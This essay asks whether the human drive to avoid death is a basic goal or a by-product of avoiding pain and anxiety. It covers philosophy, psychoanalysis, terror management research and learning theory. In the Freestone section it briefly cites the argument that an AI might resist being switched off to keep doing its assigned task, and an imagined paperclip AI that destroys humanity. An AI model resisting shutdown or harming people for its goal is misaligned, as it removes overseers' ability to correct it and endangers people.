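# Is the human drive to avoid death a basic goal or a by-product of avoiding pain and anxiety?

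## What it means for avoiding death to be a goal of its own

People flee fires, submit to surgery, wear seat belts, and mostly say that they would like to live many more years. Psychologists, philosophers and evolutionary biologists disagree about why. Some hold that humans want to stay alive for its own sake, because natural selection favoured that desire. Others hold that humans avoid death because they want other things, above all to avoid the pain and anxiety that dying usually brings. "Death avoidance" here means any behaviour or preference that keeps an agent alive, whatever its cause.

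It is hard to tell whether people avoid death for its own sake, because different motives can lead to the same choice. In an imaginary case, a stranger who can keep his word offers a healthy woman a painless death in her sleep, on some night in the coming years. He will erase the offer from her memory so that she never dreads it. She refuses, as most people probably would. If she believes him, neither pain nor the anxiety of waiting can be her reason. She may simply want not to die, or she may be thinking of her children's grief or a half-written book. She may also refuse because picturing her own death upsets her now and refusing ends the upset. Or she may not quite believe the promise, having learned over a lifetime that death and suffering come together.

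Philosophers usually discuss painless death to ask whether it is bad for the person who dies. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Death Bad?* (2020), the Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that pleasure alone is valuable for its own sake and that fear of death ruins lives through the anxiety it causes. The article disagrees with him, arguing that death typically deprives people of good experiences and that some fear of it is therefore justified. Aeon's *We might agree that death is bad but why exactly* makes the same reply, with the example that even a peaceful sleep can be bad if you miss the party. This debate concerns whether the woman has a good reason to refuse. It doesn't settle what motivates her, because she could have an excellent reason and still refuse from some other motive, but it does suggest one possible motive, the life she would miss.

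### Ends and means

A terminal goal (or top-level goal) is something a person wants for itself. An instrumental goal (or subgoal) is something a person wants because it serves another goal. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. You want chocolate from the supermarket and need to drive there, so you pocket your car keys. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the supermarket's chocolate, and you take the keys out again because you wanted them only to get the chocolate.

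He also gives the distinction a mathematical form. An ideal decision-maker assigns a utility U to each possible outcome O, and a probability to each outcome given each action A. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes,

and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest total. In his example your sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3, so giving penicillin scores 0.9 against 0.3. The terminal goal, her life, is in U. The wish to give penicillin comes from the probabilities, and it would vanish if you came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia.

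The formula shows why everyday behaviour is weak evidence of what people ultimately want. Suppose one person's U counts only distress (pain, fear, anxiety and other unpleasant states), while another's also counts being alive. Both will run out of a burning house, since staying inside is likely to mean agony as well as death. Their choices can differ only when avoiding death doesn't also reduce distress.

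A goal can be terminal without being unconditional or the most important one. You would withhold the penicillin if saving your sister somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, and, as Yudkowsky points out, nobody would infer that you had wanted her alive only as a means. Similarly, a woman who would die for her child may still want her own survival for itself, but want something else more.

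Another confusion is to assume that because a state of mind causes every deliberate act, every deliberate act aims at a state of mind. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. If she dies pushing him out of the path of a truck, the philosopher instead cites the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky answers that this feeling is part of the choosing, whereas a goal concerns the outcome the choice is meant to bring about. So if the thought of death distresses the woman who turns down the stranger, her distress is compatible with both views, because she may want to be rid of it or it may be how she experiences wanting to live.

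### Why selection favoured it, and why the person does it

Biologists distinguish between ultimate explanations of a trait, which give the reason selection favoured it, and proximate explanations, which describe the mechanism that produces the behaviour in the individual. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of hunger. Evolution gave its author a hunger drive, and he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. The ultimate explanation is that hunger helped his ancestors survive and have offspring. The proximate explanation is that his stomach was empty, and it doesn't require him to want descendants or even to want to stay alive.

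This is why the claim that evolution favoured survivors does not settle what an individual wants. An animal that disliked heights, recoiled from rotten smells and got hungry when it needed food would outlive its rivals even if it had no goal of staying alive. The claim is also imprecise biology. Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, points out that selection works through differences in reproduction, and that survival matters only insofar as it promotes reproduction. A peacock's plumage uses energy and attracts predators, but it evolved because it also attracts mates. Buss explains men's greater appetite for risk in the same way, and notes that men died seven years earlier than women on average.

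Buss concludes that self-preservation cannot be the master motive of humans or any other organism. This is a good argument against a survival motive that overrides all others, but a weaker one against survival being one terminal goal among several. Selection for reproduction could well have produced such a goal, because an organism has to stay alive to reproduce.

The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes selection as a slow outer loop that trains and constrains a faster inner loop, the individual's own learning. The outer loop depends directly on the real outcome, which is death or reproductive fitness. The inner loop learns from less data but may be misguided. Death removes individuals from the population, but no individual learns from its own death, so whatever keeps a person alive has to work on signals that reach her beforehand.

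### Fear of danger, dread of death, and preferring to live

At least three different things go by the name of death avoidance.

Immediate danger sets off reflexes and fears. In *The ecology of human fear*, Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015) propose that humans and other animals share a system of defences whose responses change as a threat grows. Its circuits extend from the cortex, which can appraise a situation, to hard-wired defensive systems in the midbrain. Someone can jump back from a speeding car without thinking about dying.

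Dread at the thought of death is different, because it can strike a person who is safe. It requires a concept of death, the understanding that a dead creature no longer acts or feels and does not come back. According to an account in *Mortality Awareness*, even a minimal version of that concept requires some cognitive ability, some experience of death (since the concept is not innate) and some emotion to hold attention on the corpse. To dread death, a person must also apply the concept to themselves. Nagel (1970) opens *Death* with a passage from Tolstoy about a man who had learned from a logic textbook that Caius is a man, men are mortal, and therefore Caius is mortal. The man had always accepted this about Caius without really believing it about himself.

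It is not obvious that the thought of death should produce dread. Buss asks why it would not instead lead people to plan their lives carefully, or to a surge of sexual promiscuity. Anyone who says that humans are "naturally" terrified of mortality needs to explain why thinking about death causes dread, and an explanation of why people jump away from cars does not do this.

Finally, people can have a considered preference to go on living. A sixty-year-old acts on this preference when she calmly chooses an operation, accepting a miserable month for the prospect of ten more years. If she feels any fear, it may be fear of the surgery, which would push her to decline it. The refusal in the stranger's case is another example of this preference. The midbrain could be responsible for the jump, an acquired concept for the dread, and plans and attachments for the preference, so a finding about one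 should not be treated as a finding about the others.

### "Innate" and "terminal" are different distinctions

A brain that learns has innate signals that mark events as good or bad, such as the pain of a burn or the sweetness of sugar. Together these signals make up its reward function. The brain uses them to build learned values, which are the worth it attaches to situations based on what it predicts will follow. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an online essay about genes and preferences, guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and desires would take millions or billions. He notes that humans have about 25,000 genes and that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. The line counts are informal guesses, and how much genes can specify is contested, but on any view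 a good deal of what adults want comes through learning.

A goal that a person learns as a means to something else can become terminal, meaning that she pursues it for its own sake, so terminal goals need not be innate. For example, a child might learn that deep water, traffic and her parents' alarm go together with fright and pain, and each acquires a negative value for her. When she later understands what death is, it acquires a negative value from the same sources. If her brain stores that value but not the reasons for it, she will go on avoiding death even when the reasons no longer apply. An ideal planner would drop a subgoal at that point, as you put the car keys back when you no longer need to drive. Yudkowsky observes that people usually do the same with plans they devised themselves. But he also thinks that they probably do not store the whole history of how their values arose, and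 someone without a record of the reasons for a value may not notice when those reasons lapse.

The narrower term "installed goal" means a goal that development reliably builds because selection favoured it, and that the individual does not have to infer from other goals. It need not be present at birth. Not everything innate is a goal, either. For example, blinking protects the eye, but a person may blink without wanting to achieve anything.

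Some philosophers would object even to the standard example of a terminal goal, freedom from pain. Bloomfield, in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, argues that pain and pleasure have only instrumental value, which derives from their evolutionary function. But his thesis is about what is valuable, not what people want. Even if he is right, someone with a toothache can want relief for its own sake.

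### Three tests

The errand for chocolate suggests a removal test, in which we take away the goal that death avoidance supposedly serves and see whether death avoidance persists. If it disappears, that is evidence that it was instrumental. If it persists, either it has some other support or it has become a learned value that outlived its origin, and the test cannot tell these apart. We can also rarely remove the goal completely. A person who feels no pain may still feel anxiety, and the stranger's offer removes future distress but not whatever the woman feels as she considers it. Many people say that they would not want doctors to keep them alive if they were permanently unconscious, which looks like a case where the wish to live disappears along with everything else they want. But someone who does not count the surviving body as *herself* could give the same answer while wanting her own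 survival for its own sake. Yudkowsky recommends questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?" for tracing where values come from, and warns that misleading dilemmas make the project error-prone.

The conflict test, in which two goals clash and one has to yield, mostly measures their relative strength. Aeon describes a choice between dying now and dying after ten years of brutal torture, and observes that if death were nothing to us we ought to be indifferent. Someone who would rather die now shows that this much pain outweighs this much life, but not that life mattered to her only as a means. The opposite choice would be more informative, because a subgoal should not defeat the goal it serves. If people knowingly chose to live on even though it meant more distress overall, with nothing else at stake, that would count against the view that they avoid death only to avoid distress. Hope, habit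 and concern for others would have to be ruled out, since each could produce the same choice. Conflicts with a third goal are even harder to interpret. Reuben Baron, in the commentary printed just before Buss's, asks what the motive is when a mother risks her life to save her child, and whether kin selection (selection for traits that help relatives) is the same as an instinct to preserve life.

Under the developmental test, if a form of death avoidance appears before the learning that is supposed to produce it, that learning cannot be its source. An infant's startle at a loud noise, for example, does not come from reflection on mortality. Late appearance is only weak evidence that a goal was learned. Sexual desire arrives years after birth, yet few would say that children infer it from their other goals. An early response may also be a mere reflex, which is no evidence of a terminal goal.

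### Four answers

On the first answer, staying alive is a terminal goal that evolution gave humans. Terror management theory, which three social psychologists developed in 1986, starts from a similar idea. According to the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory*, humans share with all life-forms a biological predisposition toward self-preservation, and they feel terror when they realise that death is inevitable.

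Another answer derives death avoidance from distress: people want to escape pain and anxiety, and they avoid death because they associate it with both.

On a third view, natural selection produced many separate fears, each fitted to a particular danger such as snakes, heights or strangers. Together these fears lead people to avoid death, without any general goal of doing so. Navarrete and Fessler's objection to terror management theory fits this view. According to Cognition and Culture's *Is terror management theory dying?*, they consider a "survival instinct" far too general to be an adaptation.

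The last answer is that people avoid death for the sake of everything else they want, because they must be alive to pursue or enjoy almost any of it.

A basic drive to avoid death easily explains why the woman turns down the stranger. If the drive comes from avoiding distress, her refusal has to be explained by the upset she feels on hearing the offer, her doubts about the promise, or a learned value that persists without the reasons behind it. Whether a wish to avoid distress could explain her refusal alone is disputed. Separate fears of particular dangers, such as snakes or cliffs, do not obviously explain it either, because the offer involves no such danger. If people avoid death because of their attachments, her children and her unfinished book would be reason enough to refuse. That view also implies that if she lost every such attachment, and expected no new ones, she would have no reason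 left to refuse.

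## The case that survival is a basic drive

The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, argued that an animal's drive to stay alive comes before its desire for pleasure. They were responding to the followers of Epicurus, who held that every newborn animal seeks pleasure. According to Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), the Stoics thought that an animal's first impulse is to preserve itself, because nature makes it dear to itself from the outset. He quotes Chrysippus, an early head of the school, who said that what is dearest to any animal is its own constitution (its make-up of body and mind) and its awareness of that constitution. Chrysippus reasoned that nature could have made animals hostile to themselves, indifferent to themselves or fond of themselves, and he thought it unlikely that nature would create an animal and then leave it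 hostile or indifferent to itself.

The Greek name for this doctrine is *oikeiōsis*, which has no exact English equivalent. Translators generally use "orientation" or "appropriation", according to the chapter *Stoic ethics*. The Stoics held that pleasure is a by-product that arrives once an animal has found what suits its constitution, much as a plant blooms when it is thriving. They therefore reversed the order of explanation that a distress theorist proposes, treating good feeling as a result of animals looking after themselves rather than their reason for doing so.

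### Infants, tortoises and chicks

The Stoics offered evidence as well as a theory of nature. The Stoic speaker in Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 translation) claims that infants want what is good for their health, and reject what is bad for it, before they have ever felt pleasure or pain. If true, this would be strong evidence under the developmental test, but nobody can observe an infant choosing before it has felt anything. A newborn may be uncomfortable with hunger before its first feed and may enjoy the milk from the first mouthful. The speaker also admits to another reason for excluding pleasure from the earliest impulses, that immoral consequences would follow if nature had put it there, but this isn't evidence about infants.

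He makes a better argument by imagining a choice between two bodies that work equally well, one sound and whole, the other maimed or distorted. Anyone, he says, would prefer the whole one. Usefulness can't explain this preference, because both bodies are equally useful. But shame or disgust at the distorted body could explain it, and wanting an intact body isn't quite the same as wanting to stay alive.

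In *On Instinct in Animals*, a letter to his friend Lucilius, Seneca argues against the view that animals move their limbs correctly because moving them wrongly hurts. If that were so, pain should stop a child who is learning to stand, but the child falls, cries and gets up again. Seneca thinks a tortoise on its back isn't suffering, yet it twists and gropes until it is on its feet.

Seneca's child is a good counterexample to the claim that animals do everything to avoid pain, but a much weaker example of avoiding death, because a child may simply want to stand. The tortoise could be acting on a reflex, or on an inborn urge to be upright that happens to keep tortoises alive. Seneca says it is restless because it misses its natural condition, but a distress theorist would say that the restlessness is itself unpleasant and the tortoise is trying to end it.

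Seneca's examples of birds are more convincing. A hen ignores a peacock or a goose but runs from the smaller hawk, and young chickens fear cats but not dogs. They react before they could have had any experience of being hurt, all of them do it equally well, and the fear doesn't grow as they get older. These are sensible reasons to think that the fears are inborn, but they don't show that the bird has a general desire to survive, because a bird with one built-in fear of hawks and another of cats would behave the same way. Seneca supposes that an animal recognises danger by feeling that it is made of flesh and perceiving that flesh can be cut, burned or crushed, and so becomes hostile to creatures equipped to do this, which sounds more like fear of injury than fear of death.

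He also argues that no animal could survive unless it desired to. But according to Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics themselves held that nature regulates the life of plants without impulse or sensation. If a plant can stay alive without wanting to, an animal's survival doesn't by itself show that the animal wants to live.

The Stoics did not think that survival remained a person's highest goal. Cicero's speaker compares the first impulses to someone who introduces you to a friend you come to value more than the introducer. In the same way, self-love leads people to wisdom, which they come to value more than self-love. Opponents of a basic survival drive can use the same comparison to argue that people first seek survival to avoid pain and then come to want it for itself.

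### Schopenhauer's animal that does not know about death

In the second volume of his main work, published in 1844, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued that animals fear death although they have no knowledge of it. They tremble, run, hide, and anxiously protect themselves and, even more, their young. Since they cannot have reasoned their way to this fear, he concluded that it must be inborn, and he thought it went beyond avoiding pain. He called it the reverse side of the "will to live", the blind striving that he took to be the inner nature of every living thing.

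Humans do know about death, so Schopenhauer needed another argument for them, and he tried to show that knowledge could not justify their fear. He argued that being dead cannot be worse than not yet having been born, which horrifies nobody, and that nothing can be bad for someone who isn't conscious. Life will be over soon anyway, and he doubted that it was worth having. If people still cling to it, he concluded, the attachment must come from something other than reflection. He noticed that we admire people who face death calmly, and he interpreted this as admiration for knowledge when it defeats the will. He added that even people whose suffering has led them to want death reach it only after a hard physical and moral struggle.

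Anyone who thinks death is bad because it deprives people of good experiences will reject his premises. Even if he is right that reflection cannot justify the fear of death, it doesn't follow that the fear is basic, because it could come from something other than reflection or a blind will. A woman who has associated death with pain since childhood might cling to life without being able to justify it, and so might someone with an inborn fear of suffocating. Many learned fears persist despite good arguments against them.

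Schopenhauer's observation about animals has a similar gap. He saw that animals show fear in the presence of danger, but whether they fear *death* is the point in dispute. His remark that animals protect their young even more anxiously than themselves is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. It makes more sense if selection favours reproduction, as Buss argued, but Schopenhauer was writing fifteen years before *On the Origin of Species* and meant his will to live as a metaphysical idea.

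### Klein, Becker and the fear behind other fears

In the twentieth century the argument moved into psychoanalysis, where the question was what people are most deeply anxious about. According to Blass, in *On 'the fear of death' as the primary anxiety*, Freud ruled out the fear of death as a source of anxiety in any form. Melanie Klein, who analysed very young children, held that it was the deepest anxiety.

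Klein (1958), in *On the Development of Mental Functioning*, claims that a life instinct and a death instinct struggle in the infant from birth. She took both instincts from Freud, but thought them inconsistent with his denial that the unconscious contains a fear of death. If a destructive force operates inside the infant, she argued, the infant is in danger and ought to be afraid. The infant feels this danger as a fear of annihilation, which is the first anxiety. It defends itself by projection, attributing part of its own destructiveness to something outside, at first the mother's breast, which it then experiences as persecuting it. It also takes in food and comfort, which strengthen the life instinct.

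The evidence for Klein's claim that infants fear annihilation is thin. In the early 1920s she began to analyse children through their play, starting in their third year, and found that many of them imagined terrifying figures and had a savage conscience. From this she inferred what must have happened in the first months of life. Two-year-olds may well have such fears, but they could have acquired them since birth. An infant also has no concept of death, so its fear of annihilation would have to be one that doesn't require the concept, and it is hard to see how an observer could distinguish that from ordinary panic.

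Her theory is also difficult to use as support for a survival drive because she describes mastering anxiety as one of the ego's main functions from the very beginning. The theory makes death the infant's primary fear, but the infant's primary goal could be to relieve that fear rather than to stay alive.

The American anthropologist Ernest Becker made fear of death the centre of a theory of culture in *The Denial of Death* (1973). His second chapter describes a dispute between two camps, which SuperSummary's study guide calls "healthy-minded" and "morbidly-minded". The healthy-minded hold that a strong fear of death is abnormal and results from bad mothering, while Becker agrees with the morbidly-minded that it is natural and universal. In his view, an organism must fear death to be equipped for self-preservation, but could not function if it felt the fear constantly. People therefore repress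 it, which takes continual effort.

The claim that people repress their fear of death explains why most of them do not seem terrified most of the time. But it would fit almost anything people said about death, because anyone who reports no dread can be said to have repressed it. Becker knew that this kind of argument had hurt the reputation of psychoanalysis. He answered that repression is a real process that psychologists can study, and cited research on people who said that death did not trouble them. The research measured changes in their skin's electrical conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. Such measurements could show that calm people react to the subject of death more than they admit. They would not show why, since a person who associates death with agony or with her mother's funeral should react as well.

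### Terror management theory

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's ideas into a research programme, terror management theory. According to the theory, humans have a drive for self-preservation but, unlike other animals, also know that death is certain and can come at any time. This combination creates the potential for terror, because people are built to want to stay alive and know that eventually they can't.

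According to the theory, culture keeps this terror under control. A cultural worldview gives people a sense that life is meaningful and standards for living well. Those who meet the standards can expect either literal immortality, as in an afterlife, or symbolic immortality through children, works or a nation that will outlast them. Self-esteem is the sense of meeting these standards. On this account, much human ambition also serves to manage the fear of death. In *Death Anxiety, Immortality Projects and Happiness*, van der Haak (2021) writes that the theory attributes art, religion, language, economics and science partly to anxiety about death. Following Becker, he calls these "immortality projects".

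If a worldview protects people from terror, as the theory claims, reminding them of death should make them cling to it harder. In a typical experiment, some American students write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die, while others write about a neutral subject such as watching television. After a distraction, everyone reads one essay praising the United States and one criticising it, then rates the authors. Greenberg and colleagues (1994) found that students who had written about death favoured the pro-American author more strongly than the others did.

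For a long time the evidence looked impressive. Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) pooled 277 experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.35 between a reminder of death and the predicted response. That is a difference of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation between the groups, which is large for social psychology. But the average will be too high if researchers don't publish experiments that fail to show the effect.

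Many Labs 4, a collaboration of 21 laboratories, repeated the essay experiment with about 2,200 participants. Some laboratories followed a protocol that the original researchers had advised on, and others designed their own. The collaboration found an effect close to zero with either approach. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected in 2020 that the collaboration had included laboratories with fewer participants than its own plan required. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the predicted effect among those that had used the protocol the original researchers advised on.

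Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many different statistical assumptions and rules for including participants. Most of their analyses favoured the absence of an effect. Their estimates ran from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations, and even the highest is about a quarter of the earlier average. This reanalysis seems to me the more persuasive one because it doesn't depend on a single choice about whom to exclude. The failure of one design cannot refute several hundred experiments with different measures, but it does make the published average hard to accept as it stands.

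The failure to replicate mostly bears on the claim about culture. If reminders of death do not make people defend their worldview, then perhaps worldviews don't protect against terror, or the reminders don't arouse any. In either case, people could still have a basic drive to stay alive. A perfect replication would not have established such a drive either. If people dread death only because they associate it with suffering, a comforting worldview might still help them manage that dread.

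Some experiments ask the comparison group to write about dental pain, to check that writing about death has a stronger effect than writing about any unpleasant topic would. This is a useful control, but dying is likely to be much worse than a visit to the dentist, and the usual instructions ask participants to imagine dying as well as being dead. Van der Haak notes that both Becker and terror management theory treat fear of the dying process as an important part of death anxiety. An experiment that arouses the fear of dying and the fear of being dead together can't show which one causes the effect.

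### Is there anything for selection to build?

Kirkpatrick and Navarrete (2006) disputed a premise that the experiments do not test, that there is a general survival instinct. They argued that selection produces solutions to specific problems, and that staying alive is too general to be one. An animal has to run or freeze when it meets a leopard, vomit when it has eaten rotten meat, and find shelter when it is cold. An instinct only to survive would not help in any of these situations, whereas a specific response to each would keep the animal alive without such an instinct. They also doubted that selection would produce a terror so disabling that people needed culture to suppress it. Anxiety is useful because it prompts action, and if it did more harm than good, selection could have made it weaker.

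Landau and colleagues (2007) defended terror management theory, replying that it does not require a single survival mechanism. They argued that humans can have both a general inclination to go on living and many specialised adaptations that serve it.

The critics are right about mechanisms that produce behaviour directly, such as reflexes, which have to respond to something in particular. Their argument is weaker against a *goal* in a creature that can plan, because a goal doesn't have to include instructions for reaching it. The sixty-year-old who chooses an operation faces a danger that no ancestor could have treated. She doesn't need an inborn response to tumours, only a preference for staying alive and the ability to work out what threatens her life. Hunger also motivates people without specifying how to get food. But a full stomach signals to the brain that eating has succeeded, and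 avoiding death produces no comparable signal.

The reply from Landau and colleagues also creates a problem for terror management theory. If "self-preservation" is only a convenient summary of fears of predators, heights, poison and so on, then knowing that everyone eventually dies doesn't frustrate any of them. Someone who fears snakes can satisfy that fear completely by moving somewhere without snakes, even though he will still die one day. The certainty of death conflicts with what people want only if they want continued life as such. Terror management theory depends on that conflict, so it requires a general inclination to stay alive.

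Even then, people might not want survival for its own sake. Those who wanted to live only as a means to other goals would also be dismayed to learn that they must die. So the reply shows that the theory is consistent with evolutionary biology, but it gives no independent reason to think that evolution produced the goal.

### Freestone's claim that there is only one goal

In an essay on artificial intelligence, Freestone makes a more sweeping argument that tries to avoid the question of mechanism. He argues that nothing can pursue any goal unless it persists, so self-perpetuation is the final goal, if anything is, and everything else organisms do is a means to it. He therefore objects to the common idea that an AI would protect itself only as a means to whatever goal its designers had given it. On that view, an AI told to manage a calendar might resist being switched off because it couldn't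 manage the calendar while off.

His main example is a species of glowing bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid feeds the bacteria, and their light hides its silhouette from predators below. Each bacterium constantly releases a small amount of a signalling substance. The substance drifts away in open water, but it builds up among the crowded bacteria inside the squid until a detector in each cell switches on the genes for producing light. The bacteria therefore glow only where it benefits them, since producing light in open water would expose them.

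The bacteria's switch doesn't involve wanting anything. Freestone agrees that the bacteria have no conscious or deliberate goals and that even survival is not a goal in the full sense. He also concedes that his principle, that things better at perpetuating themselves tend to do so, is a tautology. The principle can still be a useful reminder of why the world contains the organisms it does, and it gives an ultimate explanation of why the bacteria have the switch. But it can't show what a bacterium or a person is trying to achieve.

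Being necessary for everything else also doesn't make survival the final goal. A violinist has to be awake to play, but she doesn't play in order to stay awake. Being alive is necessary for all human projects in the same way, and that fact is at least as good an argument for the view that people want to live so they can pursue those projects.

Organisms also do not always put their own persistence first, contrary to Freestone's claim that they must. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. Their genes persist in their offspring, so the claim fits salmon only if "self-perpetuation" shifts from meaning the persistence of the animal to meaning the persistence of its genes. But a person deciding whether to have an operation is concerned with herself, and she may be decades past reproducing.

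Freestone himself gives another counterexample. He imagines an AI so absorbed in making paperclips that it destroys humanity and then shuts down, because nobody is left to run the power stations and it has no drive to keep itself going. It would still have pursued its goal very competently until it shut down.

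## The case that avoiding death derives from pain and anxiety

Epicurus taught that the aim of everything people do is to be free of pain and fear. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, a summary of his ethics, he calls pleasure the first good that humans recognise and the starting point of every choice and avoidance. By pleasure he mainly meant a body without pain and a mind without disturbance, so he came close to saying that people want, above all, to escape distress. He expected a sensible person to turn down pleasures that bring greater trouble later and to put up with pain that prevents worse pain, so someone who cares only about distress can still choose to have an operation.

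Epicurus treated freedom from pain and anxiety as the goal of life and gave being alive no comparable place in his ethics. He argued that everything good or bad for a person depends on sensation, and that death ends sensation. In his view, death cannot harm us because it is absent while we exist, and we no longer exist when it arrives. He concluded that the fear of death rests on a mistake, and that anyone who understood this would stop longing for immortality. If he was right, that longing depends on a false belief, whereas a desire to survive for its own sake should remain after the belief is corrected. His followers claimed that the argument calmed them, but they are not a neutral sample because their school prized calm.

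Epicurus also noticed that most people sometimes flee death as the greatest of evils and at other times want it as a rest from the evils of life. A single motive, the wish to escape distress, explains both attitudes, but they also fit the Stoic view if severe suffering can outweigh a real attachment to life.

### Freud on what people fear when they fear death

Freud (1922) starts from a similar idea in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*. He writes that mental processes begin in an unpleasant tension and take whatever course will reduce it, which he calls the pleasure principle. On his account, a danger is something in the outside world that arouses unpleasant anticipation.

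Freud thought the pleasure principle could not keep anyone alive by itself, and called it useless and even dangerous for an organism that has to cope with the outside world. In his account, an instinct for self-preservation makes it give way to a "reality principle", which leads people to postpone satisfaction and tolerate discomfort in the meantime. This makes Freud hard to use in support of the view that people avoid death only to avoid distress, because he assumes a separate instinct for self-preservation. But a creature that remembers what usually follows its actions could learn to wait, and to accept small pains, without such an instinct.

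Freud explained the fear of death in two later books. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), he argued that death is an abstract idea to which nothing in the unconscious corresponds, so the fear must be of something else, which he took to be the loss of love and protection. He believed that a child develops a superego, a part of the mind that takes over the parents' role of judging and protecting, and that to the ego, living means feeling loved by the superego. A person in overwhelming danger feels deserted by every protecting power, much as an infant does when separated from its mother. In *Inhibitions, Symptoms and Anxiety* (1926), he added that nobody has ever experienced anything like death, or that if they have, as in fainting, the experience has left no trace. He therefore compared the fear of death to the fear of castration. He thought a child can imagine that loss because it has already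 lost other things, such as the breast at weaning.

It is hard to see how anyone could test whether a frightened person feels abandoned by a superego. The argument that people cannot fear what they have never experienced is also hasty, because, as Seneca noted, young chickens fear cats before any cat has hurt them.

Freud's account of infant anxiety is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the superego. When the mother is away, the infant's needs go unmet and its discomfort grows. Once it has learned that her presence ends the discomfort, it becomes anxious as soon as she leaves, before it is hungry, because discomfort has followed her absence in the past. If the idea of death could become frightening in the same way, people might dread death without ever having wanted survival for itself.

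### How pain could teach an animal to avoid danger

Psychologists have a simple formula for this kind of learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Adapted to the value of a cue, it is

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value).

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate determines how much of that error the learner corrects at each step.

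Suppose a small child is indifferent to the red glow of a stove, so its value is 0. A burn has an unlearned value of −10, and her learning rate is 0.5. After the first burn, the glow's value is 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. After the second it is −5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 5) = −7.5, and after the third it is −8.75. The steps shrink because each burn surprises her less, and the value approaches −10 without passing it.

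This is enough to change what she does. If there is a biscuit worth +3 beside the glowing stove, fetching it scores 3 − 8.75 = −5.75, and staying away scores 0. She therefore stays away, although nothing in the calculation represents death or even injury.

The same process can work backwards from one cue to an earlier one. Suppose her father always shouts "hot!" just before she sees the glow. If we ignore the allowance for delay, the value of the shout moves halfway from 0 to −8.75, reaching −4.375, even if she isn't burned that time. After a few repetitions, the shout alone will stop her.

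Edges and large animals can acquire bad values in the same way. After falling down some steps, a child becomes wary of other drops, and after a dog bites her, she becomes wary of other animals with teeth, provided her brain treats the new cases as similar to the old ones. By adulthood, she avoids cliffs, fires and bears without needing a goal of staying alive.

This kind of learning starts early. In *The Gift Nobody Wants*, a book about pain (Brand and Yancey, 1993), the surgeon Paul Brand describes gently pricking his infant grandson's fingertip with a pin. The baby pulled his hand back, frowned, and looked at the finger and then at his grandfather. Brand thought the baby was already learning something about pins, though he was much too young to understand why they were dangerous.

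The formula also implies that fear should fade. If the child sees the glow and nothing hurts, the glow's value rises from −8.75 to −4.375, then to about −2.2 the next time. But a child who keeps away from stoves never sees the glow without being hurt. O. H. Mowrer proposed in 1947 that avoidance involves two kinds of learning. A cue first becomes frightening because pain follows it, and then relief from the fear rewards whatever the animal did to get away. In experiments that Richard Solomon and colleagues published in 1953, dogs that had learned to jump a barrier to avoid a shock often kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the shock was switched off. Such a persistent habit can look like a basic goal even though it began with pain.

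A defender of innate drives conceded much of this in an online discussion about whether AI systems would share human motives. The defender had given staying alive as an example of something that evolution might have made an end in itself. Another participant objected that the goal of avoiding death is mostly learned and instrumental, since humans are born without a concept of death. The defender agreed and suggested avoiding bodily injury as a better example, because pain is an innate drive for that purpose. This concession is notable because the defender argued elsewhere in the discussion for a wide range of innate social drives, including one for revenge. But neither participant traced the fear of death to pain, and their agreement is not evidence about how brains work.

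### Learning from a danger that kills

Since no animal learns from its own death, the most serious dangers appear to be the ones that pain can't teach.

Near misses partly solve this problem. A child falls off chairs and low walls long before she encounters a cliff, and because the small falls hurt, she will be careful near large drops. Adults have to keep her alive while she is learning, and human babies do need a great deal of supervision because many things that could kill them don't frighten them. But mild exposure to some dangers doesn't teach people to avoid them. For example, carbon monoxide has no smell, and a small dose may cause only a headache that the victim blames on something else.

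A child can also learn by watching others. If she sees another child scream after touching a wasp, or sees her mother look alarmed when she steps into the road, the fright is unpleasant enough to give wasps and roads a negative value. This learning requires only that other people's alarm feels bad to her. It can teach her to avoid a danger that would kill her the first time she met it, as long as somebody nearby already fears it.

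Language extends this much further, and most people who fear carbon monoxide do so because someone told them about it. A father could frighten his daughter by telling her, falsely, that the gas will make her choke in agony, because she fears pain. But if he truthfully says that she might fall asleep and never wake up, he has described nothing painful, so the warning will frighten her only if never waking up already seems bad to her.

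A distress theorist could say that she picked up this attitude from her parents, as she did their fear of traffic. That would explain how the dread of death spreads, but if every generation learned it only from the one before, the theory would not explain how it began.

Grief is a better answer, because other people's deaths hurt the living, sometimes more than a burn does. A child whose grandmother dies misses her, sees her parents cry and perhaps remembers a frightening hospital room. The idea of death then acquires a negative value, which spreads to her own death once she understands that she will die too. This explanation doesn't require anyone to want survival for its own sake. It implies that people who have never lost anyone, or seen others grieve, should mind the prospect of their own death less, at least until they learn to fear it in some other way.

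### Switching off the alarm

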